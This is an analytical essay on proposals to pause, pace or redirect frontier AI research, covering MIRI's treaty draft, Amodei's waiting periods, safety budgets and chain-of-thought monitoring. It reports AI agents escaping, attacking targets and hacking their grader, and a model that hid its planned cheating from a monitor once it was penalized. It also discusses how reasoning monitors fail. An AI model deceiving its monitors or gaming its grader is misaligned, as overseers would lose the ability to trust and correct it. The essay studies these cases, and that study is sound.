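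Governments would enforce the limits by finding the world's existing AI chips, tracking new ones and sending inspectors into data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the members would respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then with any other means they had of disrupting the work.

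### Why the draft limits research as well

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and a cap on computing alone would be much easier to accept. They propose restricting research as well because models also improve when researchers find better algorithms. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without anyone's approval.

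If the authorities responded by lowering the limits every year, the allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to less than one within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. Governments could prepare for a steady decline in the computing needed, but they might get no warning of another jump. Researchers might also find an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs too little computing for chip inspectors to notice.

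The draft would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Self-driving cars and other specialized systems would be exempt. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done banned research.

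Restricting research would change the AI research community far more than a cap on computing would. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction would do almost no damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may well do the same for a general one, and somebody would have to decide which papers were safe to write.

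### How long a halt would last

Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last decades. Five years could reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders end it early. Before the halt ends, they might want to see several years of success in alignment research, a consensus on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

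They acknowledge that people would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. A government could also abuse its power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone controlled it at all.

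Some companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to be given it. More capable systems would have a better chance of solving it, but would also be more dangerous if misaligned.

### Anthropic's report on AI that builds AI

The case for slowing down without stopping has come largely from inside AI companies. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made it in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. They reported that by May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They warned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

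A test with a fixed goal is more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This looks a lot like MIRI's description of Go, where computers spent little time at the human level before passing it.

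In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open safety research problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

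Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which they believe the industry is heading toward, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI designs its own successors. Rare faults in today's models might then become more common with each generation, while people understood them less, until nobody was in control.

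Because of the third possibility, Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. They expect Anthropic would use it if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Checking would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. One laboratory could pause alone tomorrow, but Favaro and Clark think that would mostly change who was in the lead.

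The timing made some readers suspicious. A critical Chinese analysis, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before the report and released two new models five days after it. The report's figures were evidence of how close the danger was and also, for investors, of how good the product was. None of this makes the figures wrong, and a company that promises to stop if others stop can keep going while they do without breaking its promise. But the promise doesn't require the company to give anything up until the others agree.

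The experiment with the agents is also a problem for MIRI's draft. Inspectors who look for forbidden research by interviewing the people able to do it will find less once AI designs the experiments. Scher and colleagues partly foresaw this. They wrote that if AI could do much of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, and that this would be much more intrusive. They thought their agreement would probably have been enough if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could change that.

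### What the July petition asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, 1,134 employees of frontier companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web. The count later reached 1,224. Google and Meta alone employ far more people than that, and most of them don't build frontier models, so the total doesn't measure what share of the researchers agreed.

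The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signers did not ask for a stop or a pause. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, either. They argued that no company or country can slow the field alone, so someone must first build the means to do it together.

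Governments could already delay individual products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another model after officials raised similar concerns. The signers wanted a way to slow all the leading developers at once.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, complained that the petition understates the danger. Anyone who read only its request would gather that progress might need managing, but not that some of the signers' colleagues thought it might kill everyone. But a milder text attracts people who would never sign a stronger one, and their signatures may influence a government more. MIRI's agreement would also need the tools the signers asked for. Scher and colleagues themselves propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, because the political will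 for a full halt does not exist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, although he would have gone somewhat further. Soares's complaint would look much stronger if a government built the tools, never used them and considered the problem solved.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted group, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

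He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he argued that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good explanation of why he changed his mind, but it assumes that dangerous systems will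 resemble the ones now available for study, which MIRI denies.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. He called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the five elements of the proposed law:

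- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers could block a model's release, and even its training.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
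- Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The newest idea is a waiting period. A company can now use a model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends, and the better each model is, the faster the next one arrives. Amodei would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model this way. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents as a sign of commercial pressure on the company. During the wait, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work.

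Anthropic also delayed the start of main training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could abandon them. But they are costly for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, and they go well beyond the conditional promise in June.

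### How much time a waiting period buys

Two days after Amodei's second essay appeared, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of a waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how fast AI might reach superintelligence once it is doing AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

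Amodei had hoped for a year or two. Even if each day of a longer wait worked as well as each day of the 60-day one, a single year would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model. The forecast depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. The waiting period is also only one of Amodei's five rules. The last rule could hold a model back for as long as its safety lagged behind its capability, but its strength depends on who sets the safety standard and how strict it is. Amodei has given much less detail about this rule than about the wait.

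The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised that to 85. If six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he assumes, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days.

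The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who thinks that a slower driver can see further, because researchers learn from each model how to make the next one safe. The real disagreement is over whether they learn fast enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that they do without arguing for it. He thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's standard would leave most of the danger in place.

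### Who would set the pace

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, sees the companies' proposals as regulatory capture, in which businesses shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. According to Fudan University, after Anthropic's June report he accused the company of using fear to get government protection and suppress cheaper open-source rivals. In September he asked why the companies needed anyone's permission to slow down, a question Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That month he also told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

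He is right that a company can slow down by itself, and Anthropic's steps in November needed no new law. But Amodei says some useful forms of coordination among competitors are legally difficult without government support, and companies that agree to hold back their products can look very much like a cartel.

On 30 November Sacks objected more specifically to a proposal to apply safety rules to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. He said the cost would fall on smaller developers and favour the big laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Lawmakers could choose a higher threshold, and Amodei says he wants to cover only companies at or near the frontier. But if algorithms keep improving, lawmakers will eventually have to lower any threshold to cover models with the same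 abilities, and the rules will then apply to smaller developers too. The charge of capture makes less sense against MIRI's proposal because, although its limit is lower still, it would prohibit the largest companies from training new frontier models at all.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is sincere but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic sold its first shares in November, as planned. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry decide how to regulate itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and the government can impose heavy fines.

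Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that, sits in the same office and has the same skills will sooner or later apply for a job there. If the industry's backers pay evaluators as much as Anthropic pays its staff, the evaluators are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

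Amodei's November proposals partly answer the first objection, since testers with legal power to block training would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. The problem of who pays the evaluators remains, although the government could solve it by charging the companies a fee and paying the evaluators itself.

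### Whether the work would start again

Some people oppose a pause because they want superintelligence and fear that this is the best chance to build it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous online essay, argues that improving chips and rising investment drive AI forward. Chips improve slowly but fairly dependably, whereas investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would frighten investors away, and they would be hard to win back. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

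Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, finds it hard to understand the fear that halting AI research would mean giving up AI forever. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares it to meeting someone who is on fire and won't let her put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She also objects to the assumption that people today should make an enormous sacrifice to prevent their successors from making the decision.

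Grace has the stronger argument about permanence. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving after the investors left, so restarting would take less investment each decade. The essay gives a reason to expect a long delay, perhaps of decades. Such a delay would do real harm, but society can recover from it, unlike extinction.

A treaty would be harder to reverse than a loss of investment. MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as training, and the agencies that enforced it might acquire an interest in their own survival. Officials would also expect to be blamed for lifting the ban too early, but not for keeping it another year. Grace's point that people will remember what they are missing applies here too, but those people would have to persuade a council of governments as well as some investors.

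Other critics worry that the work would restart too quickly. If chip factories kept running during a pause on large training runs, developers could accumulate computing power and use it all at once when the pause ended. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing available for the largest run triples each year, and that algorithms also improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. After a five-year ban on large training runs alone, each would have grown by a factor of 243, so the first new model could have about 59,000 times as much effective computing as the last one before the ban. People would face a large jump in ability without intermediate models to learn from.

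That figure is probably too high, because researchers need large experiments to find some of the improvements, and a ban would prevent those experiments. If the ban also stopped research, as MIRI proposes, only the stored chips would matter and the factor would be 243. If investors left, as wolajacy predicts, companies would buy fewer chips and the factor would be smaller still. Someone who fears that a pause would end the boom therefore has less reason to fear a sudden jump after it.

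Scher and colleagues considered going further by dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries time to intervene. They decided to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and accepted that a violator could move faster.

Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the ban gradually. If they tripled the limit each year, developers could study each generation of models before training the next. Scher and colleagues mention a single monitored project among their conditions for ending the halt. That project could proceed in the same way, provided that no government left the agreement first and used its stored chips to get ahead.

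## Changing how research effort is divided

Many researchers who would never support a halt still think too few of their colleagues work on safety. They would let the field continue building more capable AI but shift more of its people, money and computing power to safety. A single company or funder could start doing this now, without a treaty, though it is hard to decide which work counts as safety.

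### Getting the protection first

The reasoning goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity might destroy itself and doubted that bans would prevent them. If a technology is feasible and worth a lot of money, someone will probably develop it, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single violation could destroy humanity.

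People have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and therefore over their order, so Bostrom proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. In biology, this would mean having vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before anyone has new biological weapons. He counted a technology as neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a country he considered responsible developed it.

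A program that finds software flaws looks neutral by this test, but it matters who has it first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, some for less than $50 a run. Restricting access to such a model gives defenders time to fix the flaws before attackers have a similar one.

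Bostrom included superintelligence itself among the technologies to develop early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with other dangers, for instance by speeding up the development of defences against self-replicating nanomachines. People who use his idea today mostly apply it within AI, and want reliable ways to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one. Their argument is stronger if preparation can reduce the danger, because postponing it is then worthwhile even if people must face it eventually.

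### A third of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, which would be true only if roughly another third went to neither. They didn't derive the fraction from anything, so it is best read as showing how unbalanced they think the field is.

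The money would pay for two kinds of work. The first would try to make AI reliably safe. Researchers would look for ways to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, make them behave predictably in new situations, and see what happens inside them. The second would help people govern AI or limit the damage when safety fails, through tests for dangerous abilities, assessments of risk to society, and defences against misuse. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies can't solve these problems by training bigger models, although that works for many problems of capability. They admit that nobody knows whether research will produce solutions in time.

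Estimates of safety's share of AI publications range from 1 to 3 percent. Semafor reported in 2024 that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory had found 2 percent. The share has since risen, at least at the three leading machine learning conferences, where safety papers went from 0.3 percent of those accepted in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure does not yet include one of the three conferences. The count used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts, and it omits the preprints and online reports in which much safety work appears.

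*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used titles to classify the research listed on three companies' websites, and found that safety's share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. The fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams now publish more. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

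But the demand concerns budgets, and published papers are a poor guide to those. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, pledging 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account.

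Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing. This would make a broken promise easier to spot, but would measure effort only crudely. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the proposal, explains that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model does. A company could therefore employ many safety researchers and still report that only a small percentage of its computing goes to safety.

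### What moving thirty researchers would do

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 3 on safety and 97 on capabilities, and 30 of the capabilities researchers switch to safety. If capability progress depends only on how many people work on it, the progress that 97 people would have made in ten years takes the remaining 67 about 14.5 years (970 researcher-years ÷ 67). By then, the 33 safety researchers will have put in about 478 researcher-years, compared with the 30 that the original 3 would have put in over ten years.

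Safety gets sixteen times as much work, mostly because eleven times as many people work on it. The delay multiplies the amount of work by only about 1.45, so someone who dislikes slowing AI down could still want most of the benefit of this change.

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort, though, because progress also depends on chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of research computing at three companies. Frontier companies have many plausible ideas and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work. If a company moves 30 researchers off capabilities work and leaves all the chips with the other 67, capabilities progress will slow much less than the change in headcount would imply.

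To see how much less, suppose the speed of progress is proportional to people^0.3 × computing^0.7. The exponents are invented. With computing unchanged, the 67 researchers make progress at (67/97)^0.3, or about 89 percent, of the old speed.

| What drives capability progress | Time to make ten years' progress | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 14.5 years | 478 |
| People and computing, with all the chips left on capabilities | 11.2 years | 369 |
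| Computing only | 10 years | 330 |

If the company moved 31 percent of the chips along with the people, the middle row would go back to 14.5 years.

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks shortages of computing might not slow AI's self-improvement until late in the process, while Epoch AI argues that self-improvement could stall much sooner if research needs both labour and chips. The more progress depends on chips, the less a funder can slow it by hiring people away.

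It is also getting harder to say who counts as a researcher. Anthropic estimates, as IT之家 reports, that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic can reassign a thousand Claude agents in an afternoon. Their work depends on how the company assigns its computing, so a promise about staff would give little indication of what the agents work on.

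The last column of the table is also weak because it assumes that the thirty newcomers are as good at safety research as the three people who chose it first, and that they have the equipment they need. Leike's team, for example, had the people but was short of chips.

IFP, a Washington think tank, would make the division of effort depend on the danger. Under its version of pacing, policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing and talent into either making automated research safer or spreading existing AI through the economy. Only the first option adds safety research, but the second might appeal more to a company because it can sell the results.

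### Judging a single project

A funder with a third of the budget to spend needs a way to choose projects. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger described, for each of 29 research areas, a scenario in which it could help humanity survive and ways its success might do harm. They were especially concerned with what happens when many AI systems serve many people. For instance, a method that helps an assistant learn what its owner wants makes the assistant safer for that owner, but does nothing to stop thousands of obedient assistants with competing owners from ruining something everyone depends on.

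An assessment of this kind makes researchers think about consequences they might have ignored. But it produces a few paragraphs of judgment, and a researcher who wants the project to go ahead can usually write favourable ones.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a more measurable standard in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022): a safety project should improve safety by more than it advances general capabilities. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire on how their work might hasten dangerous AI and whether it helps with general aims such as reasoning, planning or efficiency.

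As an example with invented numbers, suppose models typically gain 3 points on a safety test for every 5 points they gain in capability. Method A adds 5 points of capability and 4 of safety, which is 1 point of safety more than the trend. Method B adds no capability and 2 points of safety, all of it beyond the trend. Method B does better by this standard, although its total gain in safety is half as large.

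Companies would probably prefer method A because it also improves the product, and a safety method only protects people if it is used. If rivals would have found the same 5 points of capability within a month, developing A speeds up the field very little. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is more useful for dividing a public research budget than for predicting what will make deployed systems safer.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

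The most famous example of the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that raters like. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed it for deep learning in 2017, partly as a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, a product that millions of people wanted. The method made models more obedient and less offensive, but it also helped start the commercial race that now worries many safety researchers.

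To find out how common such overlap is, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, with their general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

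Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40 percent as low, and the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation problems that researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the figure was 62.1 percent. The correlations with the computing used in training were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent, so a company could raise its alignment score simply by spending more on training.

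Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for passing off a gain in capability as progress in safety. They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended reporting that correlation for every new safety benchmark.

Their finding is easy to overstate, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers, and people like clever answers. Neither benchmark does much to measure whether a model would deceive its overseers or resist being switched off, which is what most people who want more alignment research are worried about. Ren and colleagues concede that the benchmarks would miss such cases. Comparing finished models also doesn't show what any single research project added to them.

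Later tests measure dangerous behaviour more directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily a model picks a harmful tool when one is available, and finds that this tendency is only weakly related to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models, had one of the worst results, while the highly ranked Claude 4 Sonnet did much better than most of its peers. This supports the case for separate safety work, since greater capability evidently did not make models more restrained.

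Safety tests often disagree with each other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) checked several benchmarks for AI agents and found a median correlation between them of only 0.22. Two of the benchmarks had seemed to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but this effect disappeared with 18 models. The analysis found no basis for treating the scores as measurements of a single quality called safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar result with 56 benchmarks. Capability tests that share a label tend to rank models alike, unlike safety tests that share a label. The safety tests aren't necessarily badly made, because "safety" may cover several unrelated things.

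An auditor checking the one-third demand could therefore measure how much a company had spent on safety, but would struggle to measure how much that spending had improved safety. About a fifth of the safety papers accepted at the leading conferences since 2019 are about alignment training, which is likely to overlap heavily with capability research. If companies met the target mainly with such work, they could report a major change in priorities while doing much of what they had already planned.

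### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Some requests avoid this problem because they ask developers to give up a gain in capability. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues made such a request in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can check it for signs of a harmful plan. This text should be informative because today's networks can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next word, so for a long calculation they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model therefore can't easily make an elaborate plan without writing some of it down.

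Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct results may let a model's written reasoning drift into shorthand that people can't read. Training that punishes bad thoughts may be worse. Earlier in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had caught a model planning in its written reasoning to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating.

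Developers might also abandon written reasoning. Words carry limited information, and a model could in principle think faster if it passed long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead, but nobody can read such numbers as they can read English. Researchers at Meta built a small model that worked this way in 2024.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They did not propose a ban, but a developer who found that a more efficient design hid the reasoning might decide against it or go back to an earlier version of the model.

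A company that avoids hidden reasoning gives up whatever efficiency it would have gained. That loss is small while hidden reasoning works no better than written reasoning, but it might become very large as soon as a rival makes hidden reasoning work. Companies would then face the same prisoner's dilemma as with any other slowdown, and a voluntary request would not bind them. An agreement is probably easiest to get before anyone knows how much efficiency they would lose by keeping it.

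By 2026 monitoring had become a large operation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. The monitoring also covers every use of the newer Astra. Other programs monitor the model's internal state, and an automated investigator examines anything suspicious and can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That figure excludes any efficiency lost by keeping the reasoning readable, but having invested so much in monitoring it, OpenAI has at least some reason to keep it that way.

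Anthropic relies almost entirely on AI systems to monitor its AI agents, and people see very little of what those systems check. IT之家 reports that one system checks agents' actions as they happen, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

A readable chain of thought may also be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned it in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The questions were easy enough for a model to use the hint without writing anything down, and Korbak and colleagues hope that chains of thought will reveal more on harder tasks. Still, a plan to cheat in a transcript is strong evidence of bad behaviour, but the absence of one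 is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

In July 2026, the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute raised a different objection, that "detection is not prevention". It questioned the companies' reliance on monitoring and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety. A company that catches its model scheming still has to know how to build one that doesn't scheme. But Korbak and colleagues did not present monitoring as a complete solution, and a developer who can't see what goes wrong will have more trouble learning how to prevent it.

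### The critics who want effort moved to present harms

Another group of researchers agrees that the field puts its effort into the wrong things, but counts work on extinction risk among them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made an early case for redirecting research in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, often at the expense of people who benefit least, and that companies train them on more text than anyone can inspect, some of it prejudiced. They said the models produce fluent sentences without understanding them, and readers mistakenly see meaning in the result. They also objected that researchers trying to top the rankings with bigger models were neglecting other approaches. They wanted researchers to put more effort into carefully documented data and into working out who a system might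 harm before anyone built it.

When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, several of these critics made much the same objection as Gebru had made to the pause letter. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, writing in *Scientific American*, pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography. They saw the talk of doom as advertising that made the companies' products look more powerful than they were. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a milder argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and thereby better prepare society for new ones.

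The technical part of the 2021 argument, that language models only stitch words together, has become hard to defend now that a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. But the case for working on present harms doesn't depend on that claim, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad whether or not the system behind it understands anything.

Bengio and colleagues answered in 2024 that "this is not a question of either/or", because present and future dangers often share causes and remedies. Sometimes they clearly do. The *AI Safety Index* describes lawsuits against AI companies by families who allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A model that learns to please users can fail a desperate one, and a more capable model trained the same way might deceive its overseers. Research on training models to be honest would help with both problems.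 The one-third demand also covers work on bias, so some of the money would go to problems that Bender and Gebru care about.

The answer works less well for other harms. Someone arrested because of a false facial recognition match needs rules about police evidence, which alignment research will not supply. A salary also pays for only one researcher at a time, so a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose, to some extent, between the two kinds of work.

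The evidence about public attention is better. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, now devotes 9 of the 37 indicators in its index to current harms and 4 to existential safety. We can't infer from either fact how research money would be divided, but both count against the idea that concern about one kind of harm must crowd out concern about the other.

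The critics have since broadened their case. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna treat "AI" as largely a marketing term and argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom are promoting the same story. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of general-purpose AI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. That history can't show whether the danger is real, but they also argue on practical grounds that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything and should instead build systems with a defined purpose. MIRI's draft treaty would leave researchers free to build such systems, even though Gebru and Torres reject its drafters' view of the future.

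## The case for keeping the present direction, and the evidence on it

Every proposal for redirecting AI research depends on premise 1, that the present agenda carries a substantial risk of catastrophe which ordinary correction will not remove. Some researchers reject this premise because they think the catastrophe is science fiction. Others take the danger seriously enough to work on it, but expect people to notice and repair faults in AI systems before any fault can kill everyone.

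### Shah's argument from gradual correction

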